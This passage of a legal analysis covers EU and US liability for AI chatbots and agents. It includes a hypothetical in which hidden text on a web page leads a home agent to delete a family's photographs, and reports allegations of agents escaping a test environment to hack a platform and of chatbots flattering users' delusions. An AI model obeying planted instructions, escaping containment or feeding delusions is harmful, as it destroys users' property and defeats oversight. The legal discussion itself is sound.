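The presumption for failing to disclose evidence gives developers a strong reason to cooperate. It probably doesn't help claimants if the evidence never existed, because a company cannot disclose logs it did not keep. But if the law required the product to be able to record its operation and it could not, the court presumes a defect under a separate rule for breaches of safety requirements.

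The European Union intends the presumption for obvious malfunctions to cover cases where nobody could seriously dispute the defect. An agent that wipes a disk when its user asks about the weather would probably qualify. A plausible but wrong answer about a medicine would not, because someone has to check the medical facts to tell that it is wrong.

Whether damage is typical of a defect depends mainly on similar cases. A new kind of agent will have few of them, so this presumption should become more useful as courts and researchers document more failures.

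The last presumption in the table is the most important for AI. It applies when, despite disclosure, the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. The European Union mentions machine learning as an example of complex technology, and a causal link that requires the claimant to explain an AI system's inner workings as an example of one that is difficult to prove. The claimant must argue that the difficulty exists but need not prove it or explain which features of the system cause it.

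The claimant must still show that the defect or the causal link is likely. This is a lower standard than the high degree of probability that national courts often require, but the Directive does not define "likely", so judges in different countries may set the threshold at different levels.

The presumption helps a claimant prove facts, but it does not settle how safe the system had to be. If an expert cannot explain why a model deleted a file, the court can presume what the expert could not prove. The court must still decide how many such errors the public has to accept. The presumption therefore helps little against a developer that admits every fact and argues only that its error rate is reasonable.

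### When a breach of EU safety law helps the claimant

Showing that a product breached a requirement of the Cyber Resilience Act or the AI Act can make a claim much easier, but only if the requirement already applied to the product. The Directive is complementary to the Cyber Resilience Act, according to a recital of that Act. If a manufacturer sells an agent as a phone app in 2028 without the protection against unauthorised manipulation of users' data that the Cyber Resilience Act requires, a user whose files an attacker destroys could rely on the presumption that the app was defective.

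The requirement must also be meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A rule against manipulation by attackers would do little to help a user whose agent deleted files because it misunderstood a request. The AI Act's rules against biased training data are mainly about discrimination, so a breach would not normally help someone claim for a physical injury. Reporting a vulnerability late breaks the law but probably does not trigger the presumption, because the breach concerns the company's conduct rather than the product's safety.

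Manufacturers could argue that security rules are not safety rules, because the Directive mentions safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements in its test of defect but only "product safety requirements" in its presumption of defectiveness. That argument seems weak when the damage is destruction of private data, which the Directive covers and the Cyber Resilience Act is meant to prevent.

Claimants do not always have to wait until December 2027, because the European Union's General Product Safety Regulation has applied to consumer products since December 2024. It requires manufacturers to consider security against malicious outsiders and the product's ability to learn, where these affect safety. It protects people's health and safety, so it could help someone injured by a household robot, but probably not someone who lost files. It is less clear whether the regulation applies to software sold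 on its own.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models also already apply. They include a cybersecurity duty, but it is largely about theft of the model's weights, so a court might not regard it as protecting an individual user's files.

Wagner points out a contradiction in the Directive. Under one rule, a product is defective if it lacks the safety the law requires, which suggests that a breach of a safety requirement is itself a defect. Under another, the same breach only creates a presumption of a defect. The difference could decide a case, because a manufacturer can rebut a presumption by showing that the product was safe despite the breach. The German bill copies both rules, and Wagner expects that the Court of Justice will have to resolve the conflict.

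A product that meets every legal requirement is still defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The Cyber Resilience Act lets manufacturers leave some risks in place after a risk assessment that most of them carry out themselves, but a court may disagree with the assessment. Compliance is useful evidence that a product was safe, but it is a complete defence only if following the law caused the defect. That should be rare, because both EU laws mostly set goals and leave the design to the manufacturer.

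### Defects that appear later or that nobody could find

A manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. This defence is not available if the defect lies in software, an update or a related service within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can supply updates has control, so the maker of a hosted agent is responsible for defects it introduces through later changes.

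The same applies if the product becomes unsafe because the manufacturer did not update it. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, the Directive does not require updates, but it makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by the lack of an update they could have supplied. The manufacturer is not liable on this basis if it offered the update and the owner failed to install it.

A developer that releases open weights and cannot update the copies keeps this defence, but it would rarely help in claims over prompt injection. The model was vulnerable to such attacks from the start, even if someone invented the particular attack years later.

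A manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This "development risk defence" depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not on what the company knew. The relevant period includes the time when the manufacturer controls the product, so if researchers discover a flaw in a hosted model two years after launch, the developer cannot leave it in place and argue that nobody could have found it at launch.

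This defence is a poor fit for prompt injection. Syed and colleagues describe prompt injection as a basic weakness of current models and cite a demonstration against several applications already in use. The defence depends on whether the defect could have been discovered, so a developer can't rely on it by arguing that nobody could have predicted the exact wording of an attack. It also doesn't cover a known defect that nobody can fix, though the lack of a complete fix may still affect how much safety the public can expect.

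According to Wagner, there is no known German case in 40 years in which a manufacturer successfully used the defence that a defect was undiscoverable. AI could lead to the first, because models sometimes behave in ways their developers did not expect. But AI also makes testing cheaper, and the more a developer could have tested, the harder this defence is to argue.

EU countries can remove the development risk defence, within limits. Those that had already removed it may keep their rules if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. New rules removing the defence must be limited to specific categories of products, serve the public interest and be proportionate. A country proposing such rules must also notify the Commission and wait up to six months for its opinion.

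A country could perhaps deny the defence to AI makers specifically. Germany already denies it to makers of certain genetically modified products, because the risks of those products are especially hard to predict. Supporters of stricter AI liability could use the same reasoning. Wagner, however, sees no reason to extend the German exception to other areas, and the government's bill does not extend it.

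### Why an attacker's involvement does not reduce the compensation

The rule that an outsider's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability expressly covers people who exploit a cybersecurity vulnerability. Without it, victims would often have to pursue an anonymous attacker, possibly abroad, while the manufacturer that could have prevented the attack paid less. The manufacturer can try to recover its costs from the attacker under national law.

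Under this rule, the claimant must still establish that the product was less secure than it should have been. Not every successful attack proves this, because an attacker with enough time can breach even a well-secured product, and the public is not entitled to expect perfect security.

The user's own fault can still reduce the compensation. Approving a dangerous action might count as fault, but less clearly than ignoring an update, since it is foreseeable that users will sometimes be inattentive.

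### The case of the deleted photographs

Suppose a family in Munich subscribes in March 2027 to a home assistant agent that went on sale the month before. The agent manages their calendar, heating and storage drive. The father asks it why the dishwasher is showing an error code. The agent opens a repair website containing hidden text that tells AI agents to delete the largest folder they can reach and empty the recycle bin. The agent follows these instructions and deletes 11,000 family photographs. The family has no other copies.

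The new rules apply because the agent went on sale after 8 December 2026, and the photographs are private data.

Before suing, the family should save the web page, since the attacker may remove the hidden text. They should also keep the agent's activity history and stop using the drive, because new files could overwrite what remains of the photographs. EU data protection law gives them a right to copies of their personal data, which may include records of the session. Together, this evidence could be enough to make the claim plausible.

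The family sues the agent's maker and the developer of its model. They ask the court to order disclosure of:

- the text the agent received from the repair website and the commands it then gave
- the version of the model in use that evening and the instructions the agent's maker had given it
- the results of prompt injection tests before the launch and after each update
- earlier complaints about deleted files and any reports to the authorities
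- design documents explaining why the agent could delete files permanently without asking

Suppose the logs show that the agent deleted the folder two seconds after reading the hidden text, and the test results show that 0.5% of attacks succeeded. Suppose also that an engineer had proposed asking users before any permanent deletion, but the company rejected this because test users found the questions annoying.

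The family cannot rely on a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, which do not yet apply. If the agent had gone on sale in 2028, they could argue that it failed to protect their data from unauthorised manipulation. They can still argue that deleting photographs in response to a question about a dishwasher is an obvious malfunction. The maker would probably reply that the agent usually resists such attacks, and that a successful attack is different from a malfunction.

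The court would then have to apply the general test. The family would win easily if the court looked only at this one output. A comparison with a careful human would also favour them, because no competent assistant would destroy a client's photographs by following instructions on a repair website. The maker's best argument is the 0.5% rate, especially if competing agents did no better. But the attacker needs only a few successes among thousands of visitors, and an agent that asked the user before deleting files would have prevented the loss even when the model was misled. The family would have a good chance of proving a design defect.

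The logs make the causal link fairly easy to prove. Without them, the maker could suggest that a child deleted the folder or that the drive failed. The family might then argue that the system's complexity made proof excessively difficult, but they would still have to show that the agent was the likely cause. A saved copy of the page and a record of when the folder was deleted could be enough.

The maker's other defences are weak because the agent was vulnerable when it went on sale, the vulnerability was well known, and the attacker's involvement does not reduce the compensation. The maker could argue that the family was at fault for not keeping a backup. A court might accept this in part, though many families do not keep backups and the maker could have foreseen that.

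The model's developer has a better defence, because a component manufacturer is not liable if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product. The developer would argue that every current model can be misled and that the agent's maker should not have let it delete files without approval. If the court agreed, only the agent's maker would have to pay.

The claim is most likely to fail on the amount of compensation. The family can claim the reasonable cost of recovering the photographs, perhaps €800. Wagner expects most claims for lost private data to be small and explains that the German bill does not compensate for sentimental value. Unlike a lost e-book, which has a replacement price, a picture of a grandparent has almost no market value. If the photographs cannot be recovered, the family may prove the defect and still receive very little.

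The losing side in a German civil case normally pays the other side's legal costs, and an expert's report could cost several times what a family would recover, so a family acting alone might sensibly decide not to sue. If the same website had reached 3,000 homes and each family had spent €800, a consumer organisation could claim €2.4 million on their behalf and use much of the same evidence for all of them.

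## How US courts decide whether a chatbot is a product

European Union legislation defines software as a product. No US federal statute does, although bills in Congress would, so judges decide the question under state law. In most of the cases that raise it, plaintiffs say a chatbot contributed to a suicide, a killing or a mental breakdown. In the best-known case, a federal judge let a mother sue over a chatbot app as a product. A California judge dismissed the product claims in a similar case about social media, but the jury still found the companies negligent.

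### The two tests of design defect

These claimants mostly argue that the design was defective. *The platform is the product*, an article on SCOCAblog, which covers the California Supreme Court, describes California's two tests for design defects. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-benefit test, often called risk-utility, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, given the feasibility and cost of a safer alternative.

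States differ on the test for a defective design and on who has the burden of proof. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design existed. The Florida Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), an asbestos case, and kept the consumer expectations test. In California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant only has to prove that the design caused the injury. The manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

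The consumer expectations test works only when jurors know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, rely on this test in their case against OpenAI, arguing that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Jurors can probably judge how a homework tool should respond to a suicidal child, but they have little experience to help them judge how well an agent should resist instructions hidden in a web page. Expectations may also fall as people read about chatbots' failures, which would make the test easier for developers to pass.

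### What a safer design could be

An alternative design for a car might be a stronger fuel tank. Many of the alternatives for a chatbot are features around the model, such as an age check, a limit on session length, or a system that detects a crisis and alerts a person. A developer could also change the model itself, for example by retraining it to agree with users less readily.

Developers can argue that a language model doesn't fit this kind of analysis. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out that no specific programming produces a particular answer. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a generative model chooses certain words. This objection is stronger against proposals to change the model than against proposals to add features around it.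 For example, a claimant can show, without explaining the model's weights, that an app could have asked for the user's age.

An expert could test a change to the model by asking both versions the same question a thousand times and counting the dangerous answers. This test is much less informative about a conversation that lasted months, because the user would have replied differently to a different chatbot.

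A competitor's product can help prove that a safer design was feasible. The claimant must still show that the developer could reasonably have been expected to adopt that design, which depends partly on how often the safeguard makes mistakes. Suppose 1,000 out of a million conversations involve a real crisis, and a detector catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 950 real crises and 9,990 harmless conversations. If the chatbot responds by showing a helpline number, the false alarms do little harm. If it calls the police, most of the calls would be mistakes. A jury would therefore have to assess how the chatbot responds to a flag as well as how accurate the detector is.

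### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app in which users talk to AI characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became attached to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself in February 2024, less than a year after he began using the app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app and that his mental health had declined as a result.

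The defendants asked the federal court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a claim. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. Her ruling therefore did not establish that the app was defective or that it caused the death.

Conway treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) lists the alleged design defects: the app did not confirm users' ages, did not let them exclude indecent content, gave them no way to report problems, and had characters that imitated human mannerisms. Conway accepted that the conversations themselves may have harmed the boy, but reasoned that they were possible only because of these alleged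 defects.

*New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes two earlier cases that illustrate the distinction. In 2002, a federal court in Connecticut considered a case about a player of the video game *Mortal Kombat* who had stabbed a friend. It held that the game was not a product, because the alleged harm came from the game's expressive ideas. In 2022, a Florida court treated the Lyft app as a product in a claim by someone hit by a Lyft driver, because the claim concerned a defect in the app.

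Conway's distinction is clear for an age check but not for human mannerisms, because a character's way of speaking is both a design choice and part of how the app expresses ideas. Factual advice is even harder to classify. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a claim that ChatGPT's wrong medical advice led a man to delay treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. OpenAI could cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the book's contents were not a product, much as the EU Court of Justice later did with the newspaper's horseradish advice. But the Ninth Circuit also suggested that software might be a product if it fails to do what it was designed to do. The pastor's lawyers could cite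 that remark, although it was not part of the decision.

The claim against Google matters for any company whose model is used in someone else's app. A component maker is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially participated in integrating a component into the product and the integration made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google contributed AI technology and the computing infrastructure the app needed, and Conway found this sufficient at that stage. A developer that only sells access to a model over the internet participates much less in integrating it, so a claimant would probably have to show that the model itself was defective.

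Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted the app's maker, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. Garcia relied on internal Google reports about the dangers of LaMDA, the model she said the app was based on. A developer that researches its model's risks and then helps a customer launch a product anyway could face a similar claim.

Garcia also brought a failure-to-warn claim. She said she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known its dangers, and Conway accepted that this could establish that the missing warning led to his death.

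In July 2025 Conway refused to let the defendants appeal immediately. The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026 and kept most of its terms secret. Because they settled, no jury tested the allegations and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The ruling does not bind other judges, though claimants often cite it.

### K.G.M. v. Meta and the social media cases

In March 2026 a California jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. Before the trial, the court had dismissed the claimants' product liability claims on the ground that social media platforms are services.

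According to SCOCAblog, the court reasoned that social media platforms are not tangible, and that neither test for design defects would work because everyone uses social media differently. It also said that product liability law came from a different era and that the flexible principles of negligence suited the new technology better.

SCOCAblog disagrees, arguing that an app is mass-produced because its scrolling, notifications and recommendation software are the same for every user, even though each user sees different posts. A hammer is likewise a product whatever its owner builds with it. The comparison is persuasive for a feature such as endless scrolling. It is weaker for a chatbot, which generates something new for each user, although all users share the same model and safeguards.

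Other courts have reached different conclusions:

- In *Neville v. Snap*, about young people who died after buying fentanyl through Snapchat, a California court called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims continue.
- In the federal social media litigation, a judge declined to classify whole platforms and instead considered each challenged function separately.
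- Two California courts treated the Uber app as part of a transport service, but a federal court applying California law treated it as a product.

Considering each function of a chatbot separately seems the most practical approach. A court could treat an age check or a memory feature as a product without deciding whether every sentence the chatbot writes is one.

A chatbot also differs from a social network in ways that help claimants. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), a California court said Facebook was more like a service than a product because it connects its users to each other. A chatbot user usually interacts only with the company's software, and the company's model writes the replies.

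### Why negligence may matter more

The K.G.M. verdict shows that claimants can win a case about software design without proving that the software is a product. It also weakens SCOCAblog's argument that, without strict liability, social media companies would have no incentive to make their products less addictive. Negligence verdicts also cost companies money, and thousands of similar cases are pending in California.

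Design-defect and negligence claims rely on much of the same evidence. A claimant who argues that a chatbot needed a better crisis detector will use the same test results and internal emails for both. American design-defect law already depends largely on what was reasonable, so classifying a chatbot as a product may change the result in relatively few cases against the company that designed it.

In California, though, product status still gives claimants some practical advantages. The manufacturer may have to justify its design, and the claim can extend to suppliers and sellers who were not careless. Since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), claimants in strict liability cases have also been able to use a manufacturer's later safety improvements as evidence of a defect, which the state's rules do not allow in negligence cases. This could matter if a chatbot company adds safeguards after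 a death.

A negligence claim also needs a duty of care, which companies often dispute when the victim was not their customer. Claimants can sometimes rely on a statute to define the required care, an approach called negligence per se. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* breaks down eight early claims against OpenAI. Four of them use this approach, citing California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. It will be hard to prove that a company acted deliberately when its software wrote the messages.

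### The cases against OpenAI

On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated 12 California cases about ChatGPT so that one judge could manage them. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) records that OpenAI supported coordination, while the claimants in two cases, including Adam Raine's father, opposed it. The proceeding is called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431), but the name does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a "software-based service".

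By 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated cases, now before Judge Ethan Schulman. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports this count and says that whether ChatGPT was a product was still a central question. The claimants who asked for coordination object to ChatGPT's memory of intimate details, its human-like manner and its "sycophancy", or tendency to agree with users and flatter them. They also allege that OpenAI tested it too little before release. OpenAI disputes these allegations.

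Two cases concern the same deaths. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in Connecticut in August 2025 after hundreds of hours of conversation with ChatGPT. The complaints allege that the chatbot reinforced his belief that his family was spying on him. Adams's estate is suing in the coordinated state proceeding, and Soelberg's estate is suing in federal court.

OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the case brought by Soelberg's estate, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, arguing that the state case would address the same issues. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he doubted the state case would resolve everything, partly because a duty to warn depends on which risks a company knew about. OpenAI may have known more about the risk of users harming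 themselves than of users harming others. The ruling lets a federal court consider the claims too, but it does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

State governments are mostly suing under laws other than product liability. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI using the same lawyers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded claims about safety. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Florida had brought a similar case in June. California sued in November, and KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California, too, accuses the company of deceptive safety claims.

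A deception claim depends on what a company told the public, so a state can win one without showing that a chatbot is a product. But the company might respond by promising less instead of making the chatbot safer. The public nuisance claim avoids that problem because nuisance law concerns harm to the public, whatever the company promised.

| Case | Main legal basis | Position in early December 2026 |
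|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Product liability, negligence | Settled after an early ruling for the claimant |
| *K.G.M. v. Meta* | Negligence, after the court dismissed the product claims | Jury verdict against Meta and YouTube |
| ChatGPT Product Liability Cases | Product liability, negligence | Product status undecided |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | Product liability, negligence | Free to proceed alongside the state cases |
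| Eight states' cases of October 2026 | Deceptive safety claims, children's data | Allegations only |

### Whether the chatbot caused the harm

Companies argue that many things contribute to a suicide and that a conversation is rarely the decisive one. In its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI says that Adam had earlier problems and that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to crisis services and people he trusted. Calvert (2026) writes in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* that courts will have to examine causation case by case.

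The number of referrals could help either side, because it suggests both that the safeguards were working and that the system recognised a serious risk many times but let the conversations continue. The family would still have to show that another response, such as ending the conversation or alerting a parent, would probably have made a difference. The complete chat history makes this easier to investigate than in most suicides, though it can't show what else was happening in his life.

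### Whether the answers are protected speech

The First Amendment protects speech from government restriction, and courts also apply it to damages claims. Character.AI's maker argued that its users had a right to receive what the chatbot wrote, just as they have a right to hear music or watch films. Calvert, who supports this argument, points out that it would defeat most negligence claims as well as product claims. Claimants would then usually have to meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence.

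Conway allowed the company to rely on its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She said the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. Because the ruling left that question open, Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group involved in the case, overstates it by describing it as a finding that the output is not protected because no human intended to express it.

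The argument about human intention also has a weakness, because users can learn from a text that nobody intended. A government that banned chatbots from criticising it would restrict what people could read. A sensible compromise would protect the ideas in an answer but allow claims about age checks, alerts and time limits, which don't depend on the views the chatbot expresses. Retraining a model to stop agreeing with users' delusions is harder to classify, because it changes what the model says.

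### Section 230 and chatbots

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It has protected social media companies from many claims about their users' posts. Chatbot developers could argue that their models only rearrange other people's writing and respond to what users type.

The obvious reply to this defence is that the model composes the answer. The Act defines an information provider to include anyone responsible even "in part" for creating the information, which seems to describe a company whose model writes a new sentence. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, though a remark at a hearing has no legal force. The defence is more plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page, or when the harmful material comes from a character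 that another user wrote.

The complaint in *Joshi v. OpenAI*, which concerns the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, argues in advance against a Section 230 defense. Claimants also increasingly avoid the issue by focusing on features unrelated to publishing, such as a missing age check.

### Whether users are responsible for their own acts

Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the Florida shooting, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman's delusions and gave him information about weapons and the busiest times on campus. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. American courts are often reluctant to hold a company liable for a stranger's crime unless the crime was foreseeable.

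Joshi says ChatGPT should have been able to refer dangerous conversations to a person for review. Her complaint also invokes negligent entrustment, which applies to someone who lends a dangerous object to a person unfit to use it. She argues that OpenAI could have suspended the gunman's account. The doctrine fits best if the company had clear evidence of danger before the attack. Without that evidence, holding OpenAI liable would be like blaming a car rental company for renting to a customer who appeared sober. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Joshi answers a free speech defence by arguing that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct.

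California has a possible precedent in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), which requires therapists to take reasonable steps to protect people their patients seriously threaten. That duty depends on the therapist's professional relationship with the patient. Soelberg's estate accuses OpenAI of practising psychology without a licence, but a court would have to extend *Tarasoff* considerably to apply it to a general-purpose chatbot. A duty to report threats could also discourage people from discussing their problems honestly, especially if the system often mistook fiction or anger for a real plan.

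Companies may invoke arbitration clauses or waivers in their terms of use against customers, but OpenAI would struggle to bind Adams's estate to terms that her son accepted.

### From conversations to agents and security flaws

Several of these defences are weaker when an agent acts instead of talking. If an agent deletes a folder, the developer can't easily call the action protected speech. Section 230 also offers little protection, even if the agent followed instructions a stranger had hidden in a web page, because the claim concerns the agent's action, not the publication of the page. Activity logs may also make causation easier to prove than in a suicide case.

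Alternative designs are also easier to identify, because a jury doesn't need to know how the model works to understand a precaution such as restricting which accounts an agent can reach.

The main obstacle is that agents and security flaws more often cause financial loss, whereas the chatbot cases concern deaths and mental illness, which tort law plainly covers. The economic loss rule can block both product and negligence claims for financial loss. If the Munich family with the deleted photographs lived in California, they would have good evidence of a safer design, because an engineer had proposed asking users before any permanent deletion. But they would first have to persuade the court that the agent was a product, or else rely on negligence. Either way, they would then have to persuade it that losing digital photographs counts as damage to property.

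An attacker's involvement could also reduce the damages the family recovers. The EU Directive does not allow this, but many American states let a jury assign part of the blame to other wrongdoers. The company would argue that the attacker deserved most of the blame. The family could reply that the missing safeguard was meant to prevent such attacks.

In August 2026, Techdirt reported a Ninth Circuit ruling that when an AI agent gets into a computer system, a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under federal hacking law. It may be difficult to decide which person that is. The ruling does not concern product liability, but it gives little support to a company that wants to treat its agent as an independent wrongdoer.

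A case filed on 12 November 2026 concerns such intrusions. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other advocacy groups joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. It alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a protected environment in July and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI noticed only days later. OpenAI has acknowledged an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but the groups' wider claims remain allegations.

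The advocacy groups want the court to halt the development of new models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They do not use product liability law, under which a claim normally ends in compensation for an injury. Iowa's case against OpenAI likewise includes a separate count about testing autonomous agents. Product law fits these incidents poorly because the agents were still being tested and the organisations they attacked had not bought anything. A negligence claim would not require a sale, but the organisations would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and that the law compensates their kind of loss.

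## US proposals for software and AI liability

Congress could settle many of the questions that divide US courts, including whether a chatbot is a product, but it has not passed a law on liability for software or AI. Some pending bills would give injured people a new federal claim against developers, while others would protect developers that publish information about their models, or stop states from regulating AI.

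### The plan to make software makers liable

The National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 argued that liability for insecure software should fall on the companies best able to prevent it, not on users or on volunteers whose open-source code ends up in someone else's commercial product. It called on Congress to create a duty of care that would have set higher standards for high-risk uses.

The proposed safe harbour would protect companies from liability if they developed and maintained their software securely. It would draw on the Secure Software Development Framework, a set of practices from NIST, the US standards agency, such as reviewing code and responding to reported vulnerabilities. The strategy did not define the minimum standard or the types of loss. The implementation plan of July 2023 proposed only a legal symposium to explore the options.

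Jim Dempsey, who teaches cybersecurity law at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a more detailed system in *Standards for Software Liability* (2024). A fixed list would name flaws that no product should have, such as a password written into the code. A company that sold a product with a listed flaw would be liable no matter how careful it had been. For other flaws, courts would ask whether the design was defective, as they do with physical products. A company could avoid liability for a hard-to-detect flaw that was not on the list by showing that it had followed sound coding practices.

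Dempsey would therefore test the product itself against the minimum standard, but base protection from liability on how the company developed it. An expert can find a built-in password, for example, without knowing how the company works. But one obscure flaw in a million lines of code is weak evidence of carelessness, so the company's methods are a better guide. In *Shields Up for Software* (2023), Derek Bambauer and Melanie Teplinsky proposed a similar combination, which would protect companies that follow the best practices and make those that follow the worst automatically liable.

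For an AI agent, the minimum list could ban permanently deleting files without the user's approval. It could not sensibly ban vulnerability to prompt injection, because every current model would fail. Protection would instead depend on how the developer had tested and limited the agent, such as whether testers had adapted their attacks to the agent's safeguards.

The main weakness of a process-based safe harbour is that a company can appear to follow the process without doing so. NIST's practices are broad enough that many companies can claim to follow them, but a more exact checklist would soon be out of date. Claimants can rarely see how a company wrote its code, and an auditor paid by the company has a reason to be lenient.

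Software companies also object to the liability itself, because criminals cause much of the harm and a single flaw can affect thousands of customers on the same day. The role of criminals is a poor reason to excuse a flaw that a company could easily have fixed. The risk of simultaneous losses is a more serious objection, because insurers struggle to cover them.

Some states already have a process-based safe harbour for data breach claims. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against certain claims of this kind if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. The law covers companies that hold data and is not specifically aimed at those that write insecure software.

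### Federal policy since 2025

The Biden administration never sent Congress a liability bill. It relied instead on the government's power as a customer, requiring federal software suppliers to declare that they followed secure development practices. A supplier that lied could face a claim for defrauding the government.

President Trump's administration has relaxed these requirements. Executive Order 14306 of June 2025 dropped a plan for more detailed, machine-readable declarations. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the general requirement and let each agency decide what to ask of its suppliers. Trump's cyber strategy of March 2026 emphasises lighter regulation and does not revive the plan to make software makers liable. Congress's interest in liability has shifted from software in general to AI.

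### What the AI LEAD Act would cover

The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill sponsored by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would class every AI system as a product. For claims under the Act, this would end the dispute over whether chatbots are products. The definition covers software, data systems and tools that use machine learning or "other algorithmic or computational methods" to make or assist predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions. It includes chatbots and agents, and probably model weights, but could also include a spreadsheet that forecasts sales.

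Unlike the EU Directive, the Act has no exemption for non-commercial open-source software. It defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, even for personal use. A student who heavily modifies a model and publishes it for free could therefore have the same liability as a large company.

The Act also covers more kinds of harm than the Directive. Besides injury and property damage, it includes emotional distress and financial or reputational injury. This may be the bill's most important change for agents, because someone whose agent sent their savings to a stranger could claim the money, which neither the Directive nor the usual American economic loss rule allows.

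The definition of design includes training, testing, the choice of training data, and "unexpected skills or behaviors". A developer would therefore find it hard to argue that a dangerous behaviour was not part of the design just because nobody intended it.

### The grounds of developer liability

A claimant would have to prove one of four things, on the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not:

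- the developer did not take reasonable care with the design, and this caused the harm
- it did not take reasonable care with instructions or warnings, and this caused the harm
- the product broke an express promise, and this caused the harm
- the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse, and this caused the harm.

Only the last ground is strict liability. For careless design, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". On this point, the bill is less generous to claimants than California law.

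The scope of the strict liability ground is unclear. The bill requires an alternative design under the first ground, so a claimant might avoid that requirement by arguing under the strict liability ground that the same flaw made the product unreasonably dangerous. Developers would reply that this makes the first ground pointless. However, the bill imposes strict liability even on a developer that took "all possible care in the design", which suggests that the strict liability ground covers some design flaws.

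In a claim for careless design, a court could infer a defect without identifying it if defects ordinarily cause that kind of accident and other causes were not solely responsible. A product that broke an applicable safety law would automatically count as defective with respect to the risks that law addresses, whereas the EU Directive creates only a presumption of defectiveness. The proposed American rule is stronger, but the US has few product safety rules for AI.

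A claimant alleging inadequate warnings would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. Developers would not have to warn about obvious risks, but courts would presume that a risk is not obvious to a user under 18, which would help parents in cases like Garcia's.

Under the bill, courts judge a design as of the time of sale or distribution. This works for a model that people download, but a developer may change a hosted model every month. Courts could treat each release as a new distribution. The bill has no equivalent of the European rule that keeps a manufacturer responsible while it controls the product.

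### When a deployer is liable

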